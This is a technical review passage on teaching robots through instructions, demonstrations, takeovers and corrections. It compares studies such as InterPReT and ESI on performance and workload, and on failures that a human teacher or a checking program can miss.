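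### InterPReT: explaining as well as showing

A layperson who drives badly with a game controller may still know to slow down before a bend. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people express this knowledge as instructions. A large language model turns the instructions into a small program that specifies which features of the road matter and how they affect steering and speed. The demonstrations then set the numbers in the program. For "slow down before turns", the program might contain a rule linking speed to the sharpness of the next bend, and the person's driving would determine how strong that link is.

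Of the study's 34 participants, 29 had little or no experience developing AI. Half of the participants taught a car in a racing game using instructions and demonstrations. The other half used only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could watch the learner, choose where it started, and record more demonstrations from any point on the track. They stopped teaching when they were satisfied.

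On the track used for teaching, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, with average scores of 51.5 and 49.6. (The participants themselves had needed 42 to pass a practice lap.) The group that gave instructions used about 5,500 units of demonstration data, compared with 9,700 for the other group. Zhu and colleagues call these units demonstrations, but nobody could give thousands of demonstrations in half an hour, so each unit is probably a single time step. If so, the groups recorded about 3.5 and 6.5 minutes of driving, respectively.

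Cars taught with instructions outscored those taught without them in conditions they hadn't met in teaching, by 8.1 points on new tracks, 8.5 points from awkward starting positions, and 11.0 points when random noise disturbed their actions. The sessions averaged 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two groups differed in both the kind of policy and the use of instructions. To check which mattered, the researchers retrained policies on the first group's demonstrations, using a program that the language model had written without any human instructions. These policies did worse in every condition, so the laypeople's advice contributed. But both groups could watch the learner fail and respond with new driving demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure what watching added.

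The method also can't use an instruction to perform better than the teacher. If a person says "go fast" but drives slowly, the car learns that "fast" means that slow speed.

### How much work each kind of teaching takes

Most workload studies use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. Its scores can depend on more than the work itself. Schrum's participants did the same thing in MIND MELD and DAgger, but rated MIND MELD about 8 points less demanding. They probably found it less tiring to teach a car that was learning.

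For demonstrations, moving the robot by hand seems easier to learn than controlling it remotely. Twelve students in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) needed less practice to guide the arm by hand than to use a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse, though they preferred the remote methods for collecting a lot of data. In *DexDirect* (2026), hand guidance had an average workload score of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote systems. Hand guidance took less mental effort but required physical effort to move the arm.

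Judging a robot takes less physical effort than correcting it by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports an average physical demand of 3.8 for people who chose between options and 31.7 for people who corrected a robot by hand. It found no evidence that choosing took more mental work. The two groups of 12 came from separate studies, so the comparison is rough. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), in which people guided an arm carrying a mug of coffee, reports low workload overall and suggests that more strenuous tasks might reveal differences.

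Takeovers require attention as well as movement. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once under HG-DAgger's rules. On average, they spent 533 of 793 seconds controlling one of the robots, which left them little time to watch the other two. In *Q-OIL*, takeovers were less efficient than demonstrations for all eight participants, relative to the length of the best possible path. A person who takes over often has to start from an awkward position that they wouldn't have got into themselves.

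Better controls can save people time. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compared takeovers using a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and a hand-held device whose movements are linked to the robot's. The linked device was the quickest on both real-world tasks. Novices in Smith's study also finished sooner with blended control. The data were about 13 times as likely if blending affected the time as if it didn't, but the workload scores were inconclusive.

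Typing a correction takes almost no physical effort, but the robot may need other people's work to use it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), twelve participants typed corrections for a robot arm, for example to keep coffee away from electronics. For the tests on the physical arm, the researchers combined these corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded, so the participants' typing time leaves out a large part of the human effort.

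### Mistakes that a watcher misses

All these forms of feedback depend on the person noticing the mistake. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where an expert can't quickly recognise and react to a dangerous situation. For example, a person who sees a glass slip from a robot's fingers is too late to save it by taking over, and would have had to correct the grip earlier, when it still looked fine.

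Force is a particular problem because people often can't see it. A gripper about to crack an egg can look the same as one holding it safely. A teacher watching on a screen might approve both grips, and the feedback would then not teach the learner to use the gentler one. A force sensor could reveal the difference if the software shows its readings to the teacher.

People may also misjudge how well a policy will perform in unfamiliar situations. Zhu's participants rated how well they expected their cars to perform. On the familiar track, those who had given instructions expected better performance than the other group did, although the two groups' cars performed about equally. On new tracks, the groups' expectations did not differ reliably, but their cars' performance did. People who stop teaching when a policy looks good may therefore stop too early.

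Software can also hide failures from the teacher. In the user study of Chen and colleagues' language-guided system, a program used images to check whether each part of the task had succeeded, and asked the person for a correction only if it detected a failure. If the program wrongly reported success, the person had no chance to give a correction.

### A language model as the teacher

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ESI*, replace the human teacher with GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that can interpret images. The student is π0.5, the pretrained robot policy used in several of the takeover trials. Astra chooses the next step, such as grasping a red block with the left arm, and π0.5 proposes a short movement. Astra then accepts part of the movement, edits it or substitutes its own.

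After each round of 200 runs, a language model reads the records and marks which stretches worked. The student trains on those stretches, whoever was in control, even if the run as a whole failed. Nearly half of the candidate training examples came from failed runs. Unlike in HG-DAgger, which uses only the teacher's actions, the result depends on the model's judgement of success as well as on its corrections.

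After three rounds, Cai and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated two-armed tasks. They compared it with the original student under the same teacher, without the extra guidance or detailed subtask instructions. The average success rate rose from 30% to 49%, and the number of steps Astra had to control fell from 188 to 100 per run. When they put the original student back into the improved system, success on a subset of 100 cases fell from 52% to 29%, so most of the gain depended on what the student had learned.

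These figures measure the student and teacher together, with Astra still ready to step in, so they don't show how well the student would do alone. The test layouts also came from the collection the researchers used for training. On a task outside that collection, placing a missing digit in an equation, the improved system succeeded in 4 of 5 cases and the comparison system in 2.

The training also lowered success at putting pens in a holder from 35% to 5%. Across all tasks, the new system completed 55 cases that the old one had failed, but failed in 18 that the old one had completed. Cai and colleagues compared two versions of an automated system, so their results can't show whether Astra teaches better or worse than a person. In Chen and colleagues' trial, the human expert did far better than the vision-language model, but the system and tasks were different, so a person may not have the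 same advantage over Astra.
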